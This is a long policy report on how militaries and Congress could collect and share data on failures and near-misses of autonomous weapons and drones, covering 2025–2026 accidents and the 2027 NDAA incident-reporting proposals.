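By March 2026, BlackSea's boats were patrolling in the war with Iran. Jeans (2026), in *Exclusive-US deploys uncrewed drone boats in conflict with Iran*, quotes a military spokesman who said they had logged over 450 hours and 2,200 nautical miles. The spokesman declined to discuss setbacks in testing, including a recent test in the Middle East in which, according to one anonymous source, a boat became inoperable. The hours alone are weak evidence of reliability. Even if the boats had no serious failure in that time, they could still fail once every 150 hours on average, since the chance of a clean record would then be

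e^(−450/150) ≈ 5%.

gCaptain (2026) reported that one of Saronic's Corsair boats rescued two Army aviators off Oman in June 2026, and that three Corsairs struck a naval maintenance facility in Iran in July. The boats evidently work well enough for some missions, but outsiders cannot calculate a success rate without knowing how many set out.

### Failures in the air

The evidence is better for the April 6, 2026 crash of a YFQ-42A, an uncrewed jet that General Atomics is developing to fly with Air Force fighters. The jet crashed shortly after takeoff in California, injuring nobody. General Atomics' *YFQ-42A Returns to Flight Testing* (2026) reports that the autopilot had miscalculated the aircraft's weight and centre of gravity. The company's president said the fault was in a newly designed autopilot, according to Aviation Week's *General Atomics President Explains Autopilot Fault In YFQ-42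 Mishap*. Flights resumed on May 21, after a joint review with the Air Force and a software correction.

General Atomics was competing with Anduril for a production contract, which gave it a commercial reason to be vague, so its admission is fairly convincing. But the public statements don't explain why preflight checks missed the error.

Colonel Timothy Helfrich, who oversees the program, argued in Breaking Defense's *General Atomics CCA drone returns to flight* that the Air Force was right to accept risk in testing instead of in operations. This makes sense for a fault that destroys an aircraft, because engineers can hardly overlook it. The argument is less reassuring for faults that do no damage, which are easier to miss, particularly if the system is used in combat a few months later.

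Anduril also presents failure as part of testing. The Daily Upside's *Defense Darling Anduril Grapples with Military Tech Glitches* reports that the company's Altius drones crashed twice during Air Force tests in November 2025. A spokesperson told Reuters that the reported failures were isolated examples among hundreds of tests, and that Altius had flown more than 2,000 hours. She gave no results for those hours, and Reuters could not determine how many flights had failed. Anduril published a blog post about its testing problems only after reporters had asked about them.

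The gravest case happened in combat on July 6, 2026, when a Russian drone exploded near a gas station in Zaporizhzhia, Ukraine, and killed three civilians. Meduza's *NYT* (2026) summarizes a *New York Times* investigation into whether the drone was fully autonomous. The drones in its group of about six had cameras but no antennas for communicating with an operator, and none was transmitting. Ukrainian experts found small Nvidia computers inside. The computer in the drone that killed the civilians was unencrypted, so they could examine its stored terrain images and its code, which they said showed the kinds of target it could recognize. An operator had apparently chosen the gas station and left the drone to pick a target there, such as propane tanks. The Insider reported that the drone failed to get around a nearby building and exploded before reaching the tanks.

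This is fairly strong evidence that the drone was autonomous, though it comes from officials of a country at war with Russia. The reporters saw the wreckage of two similar drones, but their article does not show the one that killed the three people. It is less clear why the drone hit the building. The software may have misjudged the building, or something may have damaged the drone. Nobody has published a record of its last seconds.

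*Autonomous AI Drones Cause Fatalities in Ukraine Combat Test* (OECD, 2026) reports that Ukraine secretly tested fully autonomous drones near Bakhmut and Chasiv Yar in 2024, and that they killed Russian soldiers. This evidence is the weakest here because it consists of press accounts published two years later. Such a test could also conceal a serious error, since an attack on a surrendering soldier might look like any other successful strike.

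### When the log is the only witness

The Maritime Executive's *New Video Shows Rare Drone-on-Drone Boat Collision Off California* (2025) describes the video of the July collision, in which the moving boat rode over the other one's foredeck and appeared to continue on its course. A crew would have felt the impact. If the boat had missed by a metre, there would have been no damage and perhaps no leaked video. The only record of the near-miss might have been the positions in the two boats' logs, and someone would have had to keep both logs and compare them to find the closest approach.

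Logs can be more accurate than witnesses. Before the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, sailors reported that the plane was descending toward the ship, but recordings from the ship's Aegis system showed that it had been climbing. *Iterative Assessment for Military Artificial Intelligence (AI) Systems* (Kwik, 2025), a paper for the Asser Institute, an international law research centre, suggests requiring military AI systems to log every input and output in a similar way.

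Recording the software's inputs is as important as recording its outputs. A log entry that the software identified a tank with 90 percent confidence is of little use without the image, because nobody can check whether the object was a tank. But video takes up much more storage than a list of decisions, and sending it by radio can reveal where a drone is. A one-way attack drone normally destroys its log when it explodes, so if it has no antenna, its own side gets no data back.

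Near-misses are hardest to find when a weapon chooses the wrong target. Suppose a drone mistakes an abandoned tractor for a rocket launcher and destroys it. Nobody is hurt, the drone hit what it aimed at, and its unit may count the strike as a success. Dillon and Tinsley's participants were told that luck was involved, but here no one would know unless somebody compared the drone's image with what was there. Kwik cites research by Hathaway and Khan, who found that American forces devote too few resources to collecting data after attacks. Most American assessments cover whether a strike achieved its objective, not whether it harmed civilians.

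The loss of an uncrewed machine may also receive little attention. Under thresholds the Pentagon adopted in 2019, a mishap is Class A if it causes at least $2.5 million in damage, and Class C begins at $60,000. Destroying a crewed aircraft is Class A whatever the aircraft's value, but this rule does not cover small drones. Class C mishaps usually get a much smaller investigation than Class A mishaps. The loss of a drone that costs less than the thresholds may get no inquiry, and one-way drones are meant to be destroyed in use.

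A civilian accident shows how much investigators can learn from a cheap loss. In August 2024 a motor yacht on Lake Erie ran over an uncrewed research boat belonging to the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration. According to Swanson (2026), in *Lake Erie Accident Report Faults ‘Uncrewed Vessel’ Watchstanding*, the boat was worth $186,000, which would have made it a Class C loss in the military. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) still investigated and issued six recommendations in October 2026. Schuler (2026), in *NTSB Calls for New Rules for Uncrewed Vessels After Lake Erie Collision*, reported the NTSB's findings that the research boat was hard to detect and that its operators had not monitored it properly. The Navy may find this public report useful because its own boats could have the same weaknesses. But the report took more than two years, and a drone's software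 could change many times over that period.

### One fault in every copy

A software fault is present in every boat running the same version, whereas one helmsman's mistake is little evidence of how the next will perform. Anduril's May trial illustrates this. If each of 30 boats had an independent 5 percent chance of failing, the chance of more than a dozen failing together would be less than one in a billion. Shared software or instructions can make them fail together routinely, so a commander cannot treat extra boats as spares against that kind of fault.

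A near-miss in one unit is a warning to every unit with the same software. Kwik argues that commanders who learn of a fault in another unit's drones must take precautions even if their own have never malfunctioned, because both contain the same algorithm. Likewise, if an uncrewed boat and an aircraft use the same program to recognize targets, a report filed under "boats" should also reach the aircraft's operators.

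Software updates complicate learning from near-misses. A report about last month's version may describe a fault that engineers have since removed, or one that the update has made worse. Without the version number, a report may be impossible to interpret. Reports about old versions are still worth keeping because engineers can replay the old inputs to check that a fault has not returned.

The Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons requires a new senior review if changes to a system's algorithms, missions, environment or targets take it substantially outside what officials previously approved. Kwik points out that rules like this apply only when something has changed. They may not cover a unit's discovery of a fault that was there all along, even though the discovery should change the reviewers' opinion of the weapon.

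### Who can read the logs

Operators may see only a map and some alerts, and their commander may see only a summary. Reading the detailed logs often requires the maker's tools and engineers. When several companies contribute to one system, each may hold only its own part of the record. Reuters' source blamed the drone-boat accidents partly on communication between onboard systems and outside software. Investigating that kind of fault requires comparing both companies' logs, since each company may correctly find that its own product worked as designed.

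Trade secrets can prevent the sharing of information about failures even when everyone involved has a security clearance. If a company developed its software with its own money, federal purchasing rules usually limit the government's right to show that software to others, particularly to competitors. Saronic and BlackSea are competitors, as are General Atomics and Anduril. The companies have a legitimate interest in protecting their designs, but the Pentagon can negotiate access to logs before it signs a contract. It has much less bargaining power after an accident, when the maker may expect the logs to cost it sales.

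Classification can keep records of failures from people who could learn from them. A log may reveal a sensor's range or the location of a secret mission, so the military may withhold it from an engineer who wrote the software but lacks clearance for the mission. Allies may also withhold information from each other. According to The Daily Upside, Ukrainian military personnel found that Anduril's Ghost reconnaissance drone struggled against Russian jamming. That experience is valuable to any American unit with the same drone, but the Ukrainians may not want to share where and how they were flying, and the Americans may not want to share the details of a fix.

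In the Zaporizhzhia case, Russia's enemies examined the computer. Encryption would have made this harder, and a force that expects to lose drones has good reason to use it. Encryption need not prevent the force from learning, as long as it can recover the data and gives its own investigators the keys.

Independent testers are well placed to assemble these partial records. The Pentagon's main independent testers work for the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, an office Congress created in 1983 to oversee the services' realistic tests of major weapons. By law, the director has access to the department's test records and reports to both Congress and the secretary of defense. In May 2025 Secretary of Defense Pete Hegseth ordered the office to shrink from 94 staff to 46 and ended its contractor support. He said an internal review had found redundant work and that the cuts would save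 more than $300 million a year.

The services still run their own tests, so the cuts did not end testing. There is also no evidence that the cuts caused the drone-boat accidents, which happened in trials of a kind the office may never have overseen. But an independent tester is useful partly because it duplicates the services' work. GAO, for example, criticized NORAD's computers two years before the Air Force's own inspector did. An outsider with access to secret logs is even more valuable when the public can't see them. Autonomous systems also change more often and produce more data to examine, so this was a poor time to halve the office's staff.

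### Who gets the blame

A Small Wars Journal article raises the question of who is responsible when a machine selects and kills a target without human confirmation. Who might be held responsible also affects what people report. In the drone-boat accidents, the candidates included whoever sent a command, the officers running the trial, the boats' makers and the supplier of the autonomy software, and each could plausibly blame another. Britain's Watchkeeper inquiries had already found fault with both the maker and the ministry.

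The armed forces can discipline a sailor but not a company's programmer, so a sailor who expects to be blamed for a software fault has a reason not to report it. A Patriot crew might have had the same reason after an Army board recommended reprimanding an officer in 2003. The sailor may still welcome a detailed log, because it could prove that the command came from the software. Logs are likely to encourage reporting only if people expect investigators to use them fairly and not to search them for unrelated mistakes.

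Companies face a commercial penalty instead. The Pentagon can maintain a just culture and still stop buying a bad product. The L3Harris pause may have been sensible, but other suppliers could conclude that an accident involving their software will cost them money before anyone has published a cause. The Pentagon could reduce this problem by making prompt disclosure a condition of payment and penalizing suppliers more heavily for hiding a fault than for having one. Naval Reactors does something similar when it criticizes shipyards for problems they failed to list before an inspection.

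### Assessing weapons again after deployment

Kwik mainly proposes that armed forces treat their approval of a military AI system as provisional. Reviewers would keep collecting data after deployment and revise their legal assessment as they learned more. Units would monitor what the system did to civilians, share reports with each other and with headquarters, and take precautions without waiting for a full technical explanation.

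He illustrates this with an invented case. Drones pass extensive testing, but in one region they mistake civilians for targets when they see a pattern on traditional clothing from a certain angle. Several platoons have such incidents during a month of operations, but each commander sees only one and may dismiss it as an accident. Combining the reports would have shown that the errors involved the local population, but not that the clothing caused them.

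Kwik would accept several responses at that stage, such as grounding the drones or using them only where surveillance had found no local civilians. But he thinks it would be unreasonable to keep flying them after checking only for people in distinctive clothes, because nobody would yet have confirmed that clothing was the cause. Commanders should act on the broadest plausible explanation until engineers can narrow it. The Osprey program did the opposite when it let pilots keep flying after chip warnings that might have meant a gear was breaking.

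The proposal deals well with discoveries that involve no change to the weapon, and it doesn't depend on operators volunteering their own mistakes. Kwik acknowledges that its cost is a serious obstacle. Tracking civilian harm after every attack takes surveillance aircraft and analysts away from other work, and many states could not afford a permanent review staff. He presents the framework as best practice, not as an existing legal duty.

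Kwik argues that commanders cannot have criminal intent regarding a risk they did not know about, but that continuing to use a system may become unreasonable once they receive warnings. This is fair to someone who had no means of knowing, but it also means that a report can increase the legal danger to whoever reads it. A commander worried about blame might therefore prefer not to collect reports. Kwik sets this problem aside by assuming that commanders act in good faith. A force could address it by collecting reports automatically, sending them to an office outside the unit, and holding commanders responsible for failing to check them.

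Secrecy is the other difficulty, and Kwik gives it little attention. Horizontal sharing works only if the platoons are allowed to read each other's reports. If one belongs to an ally or a secret program, it may have to be given a short warning without the underlying images, such as an instruction not to use a certain software version near civilians. Such a warning would have been enough for the commanders in his example.

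### What public databases record

Two public databases try to collect AI failures from all fields. One of them, the AI Incident Database, added the June 2025 capsizing a year after it happened, as *Incident 1561* (2026). The entry attributes the accident to software failures and human error, but the only news report it lists, from DefenseScoop, does not include that explanation. The explanation does match what Reuters' anonymous source said. Someone who read only the entry could not tell how weak the evidence for the cause was.

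The OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that uses AI to summarize and classify news stories, and it warns readers not to treat the results as its official views. According to the OECD's *AI-Guided Russian Drone Kills Three Civilians in Ukraine* (2026), the drone at Zaporizhzhia independently selected and struck a gas station. But the press accounts say that an operator chose the station and that the drone exploded before reaching its target. Anyone using the monitor to study why autonomous weapons fail would not learn from this entry that the drone exploded early.

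The OECD monitor also applies its categories inconsistently. It uses "incident" for actual harm and "hazard" for possible harm. OECD's *AI-Powered Autonomous Weapon Tested by U.S. Military* groups three outlets' versions of much the same story about a machine gun that shoots down drones. The software labelled one version a hazard but labelled the other two as incidents, partly because the gun had jammed. OECD's *AI-Enabled Military Systems Escalate Global Security Risks* combines weapons from four countries. Its summary mentions harm in Ukraine, but the explanation for its classification concerns missile-carrying boats that had not yet harmed anyone.

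Counting the entries would therefore be misleading. OECD's *Anduril's AI-Powered Drones and Weapons Fail in Tests and Combat* (2025) covers several failures in a single entry, and the 2024 Ukrainian test appeared in the monitor only after the press reported it in 2026. Better software could correct the labels and split the entries, but it could not add near-misses that no journalist has heard about. The monitor's military entries are best used for finding news coverage.

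The EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to report serious incidents to the authorities, but it will not supply the missing military reports because it excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. A company that sells the same navigation software to a navy and for civilian boats could still have to report a serious incident on a civilian boat, and the navy might learn from it. Civilian operators would learn of a fault that first appeared on a naval patrol only if the navy or the company chose to tell them. In the United States, lawmakers proposed in 2026 to make the Pentagon report AI incidents.

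## The 2026 proposals for reporting Pentagon AI incidents

In 2026 both chambers of Congress drafted rules that would make the Pentagon collect data on AI failures, including those that hurt nobody. The rules are in the House and Senate versions of the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual law that sets American military policy. As of December 7, 2026, neither version had become law.

The House proposal would add a section 2224b to title 10 of the US Code, which governs the armed forces. Its wording appears in a May 2026 subcommittee draft, the House Armed Services Committee's *H.R. 8800—National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*, which lawmakers could still amend before the House voted in July. Under the draft, the secretary of defense would set up one reporting program for the whole department, covering AI systems in development, testing, procurement and use. Both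 a failed trial off California and an error in combat would count.

### What people would have to report

The draft defines a "covered AI incident" as an event in which an AI system does at least one of the following:

- It causes unintended operational, safety or security harm.
- It operates outside approved safety, legal or mission limits.
- It materially degrades a mission's performance or reliability, either in real use or in a realistic test.
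- It operates in a way that could have caused significant unintended harm under reasonably foreseeable circumstances.

The last item covers near-misses. This improves on the military's mishap classes, which depend on injury and the cost of damage. If two drone boats missed each other by a metre, the event could qualify even without injury or damage. But the potential harm must be "significant", so somebody would have to judge how bad a collision might have been.

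The program would also take reports of vulnerabilities, meaning weaknesses that could affect a mission, create a safety risk or cause unintended behaviour, even if no event has occurred. This could bring in reports like Hawley's 1992 warning about Patriot, if Patriot counts as AI. The draft uses the definition of AI in a 2020 law, which covers machine-based systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions to meet goals that people set. Patriot's target classification arguably fits, although engineers designed it decades ago and few people would call it AI. Crews would therefore need a list of the systems the program covers.

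### What would happen to a report

The secretary would have to require "prompt" reporting to a single designated official. The draft doesn't specify who in a unit has to report, and it sets no deadline, whereas European aviation law gives people 72 hours. The official would put the reports into a standard form, look for trends and issue alerts. The program would also have to give investigators timely access to logs, system data and information about the AI model.

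The official would then decide how widely the department has to respond:

| Response needed | What the draft requires |
|---|---|
| Across the department | A written corrective action plan, and confirmation that any fixes in the plan are in place before operational use continues |
| Within one program | Whatever repairs, new tests or restrictions the secretary considers appropriate |
| Local | No specific action |

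Service members, civilian employees, contractors and subcontractors could report through a protected process. If they reported in good faith, the department could not penalize them in their careers or contracts "on the basis of that report alone". The secretary would write procedures to protect sensitive, proprietary and classified information in the reports.

Each year from 2027 to 2031, the secretary would send Congress's defence committees the number of reports in each category, the main trends, the corrective actions and any recommended policy changes. This annual report would have to be unclassified, though it could have a classified annex, and the department would not have to publish it. Congress would still get a yearly count that included near-misses. Nobody could have given it such a count for NORAD's false data before June 1980.

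### The Senate's repository

The Senate Armed Services Committee finished its own version on June 10. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), it would create a repository for data on system failures, unintended behaviour and near-misses. It would also require autonomous weapons to keep records of their target selection data and logic. This would fill a gap in the House draft, under which an official could ask for logs that might not have been kept.

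Most of the committee's language on AI follows a bill that two Democratic senators, Chris Coons and Jack Reed, had introduced two days earlier. The *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026* (Coons and Reed, 2026) proposed reviews before a weapon enters development and again before the military fields it, followed by monitoring. The repository does not follow that bill, but it may have come from one by Senator Mark Kelly and Representative Suhas Subramanyam, since the committee also used large parts of theirs.

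Their bill and the House draft would collect information in very different ways:

| | House draft | Coons–Reed bill |
|---|---|---|
| Duty to report incidents | Yes, but the secretary decides who has it | None |
| Main source of information | Reports from people, followed by logs | Tests and monitoring |
| Who would receive it | A designated official | The Pentagon's testers, senior reviewers and the office that owns the system |
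| Protection for people who report | No retaliation for the report alone | None |
| What Congress would receive | Yearly counts and trends until 2031 | A yearly report on how the department is administering the law, until January 2037 |

Monitoring doesn't depend on anyone admitting a mistake, but the monitoring in the Coons–Reed bill is mainly meant to detect changes in the system, its data or its surroundings. It could miss a fault that was there from the start. Kwik found the same weakness in the Pentagon's existing policy. The bill does require testers to confirm that engineers can quickly reprogram a system after discovering unintended behaviour, which would make any report that did arrive more useful.

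The bill would also exempt operator-supervised weapons that defend against sudden or massed attacks by engaging missiles and other equipment. Patriot and Aegis both seem to fit that description, so the bill would leave out the systems with the best-documented friendly-fire cases. It also excludes unarmed vehicles, which may include boats like those that collided off California. If the Senate committee applied these exemptions to its repository, the repository would not have to include many of the most instructive near-misses.

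One of the exceptions would depend on good failure data. If the secretary found a weapon that no human continuously monitors to be safer and more reliable than a supervised alternative, the secretary could approve it after notifying Congress. A committee would have 30 days to object. To make that comparison, the secretary would need to know how often each weapon fails. Voluntary reports cannot provide that rate, as civil aviation's experience shows, so the repository would also need automatic records and the number of missions flown.

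The Senate committee would rely on the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation to check that autonomous weapons work in realistic conditions. Hegseth had already cut that office's staff by about half, and the Arms Control Association reports that the Pentagon's latest budget request would cut the office's funding by two-thirds. The office could hardly take on this work with so few people.

A separate Senate bill, S. 4656, concerns reportable events involving frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems. Such a rule could help when a language model gives a planning staff false information. It would probably not cover the recognition software in a small drone, which is much simpler but can kill people when it fails.

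### An aborted attack on a friendly truck

A hypothetical case shows how the House program might work. An American platoon is flying a reusable attack drone at night. The drone's recognition software mistakes an allied supply truck for an enemy rocket launcher, and the drone begins its attack. The operator notices that the truck's outline looks wrong and aborts with a few seconds left. One company built the drone and another wrote the recognition software, which the Navy also uses on an uncrewed boat.

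The event qualifies as a near-miss because the drone could have killed allied soldiers, but the operator has to recognize it as one. His job is to stop bad attacks, so the platoon may take the abort as proof that the system works. Dillon and Tinsley's participants made a similar mistake. If the operator had aborted only because the target seemed too unimportant to attack, he might never have learned that the truck was friendly. An automatic review of every aborted attack would catch both cases. The draft would allow the secretary to order such a review but would not require it.

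If the operator does recognize the error, he will probably tell his commander, who must pass the report on. The draft ties both its protection against retaliation and its procedures for classified information to reports made through the protected process, so it is unclear whether an ordinary mandatory report would get either. Unless the secretary treats all reports alike, a soldier who tells his commander first could be worse off than one who bypasses the commander.

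Secrecy could stop the report next. The drone's camera might belong to a special access program, which even people with top secret clearances need specific permission to enter. The draft does not give the official access to every such program, so the program's security staff could refuse to send the images. Another section of the House bill would have the Pentagon plan better networks for top secret and special access programs. Those networks might give the report a secure route, but the official would still need permission to read it.

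The operator may also worry about being recognized. The draft doesn't require removing identifying details, and his commander would know who was flying that night even if it did. The official works for the same secretary as the commander, while NASA's analysts have no power over the pilots who write to them.

Suppose the commander reads the drone's log because of the report and finds that the operator skipped the step of loading friendly vehicles' positions before launch. The commander reprimands him for it. The department can say that the reprimand is based on the log and so does not rest on the report "alone", even though nobody would have opened the log if the operator had not reported the incident. In civil aviation, the FAA's rule against using anything derived from a pilot's report would generally prevent such a penalty.

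Without the word "alone", a soldier whose recklessness was already known could file a report and claim protection from any punishment. Congress could instead deal with this by letting commanders use evidence they found independently, while barring evidence they found because of the report, except in cases of crime or recklessness.

Suppose an engineer at the software company remembers the same error from a test and wants to report it. Under the draft, the department could not act against the company's contract because of her report alone. It could still stop buying the software after reproducing the fault, and it probably should be able to. The company therefore has a reason to discourage her from reporting, but the draft mainly protects against retaliation by the department. An existing law protects contractors' employees who disclose certain dangers, though she might need a lawyer to tell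 her if it covers a fault that has not hurt anyone.

Next, the official asks for the logs. The drone's maker has the flight record, but only the software company can interpret the recognition data, and the software may not have saved the image of the truck. The Senate's requirement to keep target selection data would help most at this step, if it covered images.

The official must then choose a category. One drone made one error, the operator corrected it and nobody was hurt, so "local" would be a reasonable choice. The draft would then require no further action. The Navy's boat crews would hear about the fault only if the official knew that their boat used the same software, and the draft does not call for a list of systems that share software.

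If the official called the fault department-wide and the corrective plan included any fixes, units would immediately have to stop using the software in operations until someone had confirmed that the fixes were in place. That is a strong safeguard, and NASA has no comparable power over the FAA. In a war, though, commanders who needed the drones would press the official to choose a lower category or approve a plan without fixes. An official with a long term and a rank equal to theirs, like the director of Naval Reactors, might resist, but the draft doesn't specify the official's term or rank.

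If the official acts well, neighbouring units and the Navy could get a short warning within days, with the secret images removed, not to rely on that version of the software near allied trucks at night. But the draft calls for sharing lessons only "as appropriate", and nobody has to tell the operator what came of his report. The secretary could adopt the Army's new rule that a safety officer must respond to every near-miss report.

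The truck case may add one to the count of local incidents in the annual report to Congress. The report would also cover trends and corrective actions, but the draft doesn't require the department to show how long known problems have gone without repair. A program with a backlog as old as the Osprey's could submit every required count without disclosing the backlog's age.

### Faster deployment and access to company data

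Congress is considering these rules while the Pentagon tries to adopt AI faster. In January 2026 Hegseth set a goal of deploying new commercial models within 30 days of their public release. Section 1512 of the House draft would support this by having the department's chief digital and AI officer create a framework for approving, securing and deploying models on its enterprise platforms, the systems shared across the department.

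These platforms are not drones, so the section would not put untested recognition software on a weapon within a month, but an analyst might use one of the models to suggest targets. Section 1513 would have the Pentagon update its policy on AI that recommends or influences the use of force, with requirements for testing, human involvement and records that auditors can check.

Frequent replacement leaves little time to learn from near-misses. Suppose that each version of a model stays in use for three months, and that a fault in it causes one near-miss a month across the armed forces. If people report one near-miss in four, the official can expect 0.75 reports before the next version arrives. Assuming that the events are independent, the chance of receiving none is

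e^(−0.75) ≈ 47%,

and the chance of receiving two or more, enough to suggest a pattern, is

1 − e^(−0.75) × (1 + 0.75) ≈ 17%.

These numbers are invented. A new version may fix the fault before anyone reports it. If the fault remains, officials may wrongly dismiss the old reports as out of date.

The Coons–Reed bill sets a much slower schedule. A weapon's verification would last three years and would also cover any "substantially similar" variant. Testers would still have to check later changes, but much would depend on who decided whether an updated model was substantially similar. In a conflict, the under secretary for research and engineering could temporarily waive the updated legal review that the bill requires before fielding.

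In *Responsible Artificial Intelligence in Defense Act of 2026*, a summary of their bill, Coons and Reed (2026) argue that human oversight makes confident adoption possible and is not "a brake on adoption." They offer no evidence, but the YFQ-42A's return to flight about six weeks after its crash gives the claim some support. Six weeks is quick for an aircraft, though longer than the Pentagon's 30-day goal for new AI models.

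Contractors' main public objection is about data rights rather than delay. Both chambers' bills would presume that the government has "government purpose rights" in everything a contractor delivers, which would generally let it share technical data with other companies doing government work. A contractor that wanted tighter limits would have to justify them with clear and convincing evidence. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, the country's largest business lobby, objected in its *Letter to Congress on the Fiscal Year 2027 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026) that the Pentagon already has these rights in data developed with federal money. The Pentagon can also negotiate to buy rights in privately funded data.

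This dispute is separate from incident reporting, but it would affect the investigation of the truck. With broader rights, the official could more easily show the software company's data to the drone maker's engineers, although the contract would determine whether a log counted as delivered by the company. The Chamber has a point about incentives, because a company that paid for its own software may not sell it to a customer who can share it with rivals. Its reliance on negotiation is less convincing, because the Pentagon may not know when it negotiates a contract which data an accident will make important.

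Section 2224b would require access to logs without transferring ownership of them, and the program would have to protect proprietary information. The Pentagon could let cleared investigators compare two companies' data without giving either company the other's. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce already supports a similar exchange in cybersecurity, and wants Congress to renew a 2015 law that encourages companies to share information about threats. That law, due to expire in December 2026, shields companies from some lawsuits over what they share. The House draft has no such shield for a company that reports a fault in its AI, so company lawyers may still advise against reporting.

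### Where the bills stand

The dispute over the two defence bills has had little to do with reporting AI incidents. The House committee approved its bill on June 4 after arguments about the Iran war and Pentagon purchasing, according to Roll Call's *Fiscal 2027 NDAA approved by House Armed Services Committee* (2026). On July 14 the Senate failed to open debate on its version because Democrats objected to the war. The House passed its bill on July 22 by 216 votes to 212. *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill* (Lee, 2026) reports that most Democrats voted against it because of the war. House Republicans also arranged to attach to the bill a voter identification measure that had stalled in the Senate.

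The AI rules have had some support from both parties. The Republican majority on the Senate committee accepted the Coons–Reed language for its draft, and a Republican-led House committee produced section 2224b.

The House and Senate were reconciling their versions of the defence bill in October. On December 3, Senate majority leader John Thune said the bill had come together enough to pass if it could be attached to other legislation, according to *Lawmakers Eye Year-End Megabill to Avert Shutdown, Fund Military* (Rosenberg and Rainey, 2026). He took a procedural step toward combining it with a bill to keep the government funded after December 11. Four days later, House leaders reportedly still preferred a separate funding bill (Rosenberg, 2026, *Congress Struggles to Finalize a Plan to Avert a Shutdown*).

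The House Armed Services Committee's list of documents on the bill, *FY27 NDAA Resources*, includes no compromise text, so it is not yet clear whether negotiators have kept the House's reporting program, the Senate's repository, both or neither. If they keep only the repository, people may have little protection for contributing to it. If they keep only the House program, its official may have to investigate weapons that did not record why they chose a target.

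Both bills will lapse unless they pass before the new Congress begins on January 3, 2027. Sponsors would then have to reintroduce the reporting rules in a House that Democrats will control.
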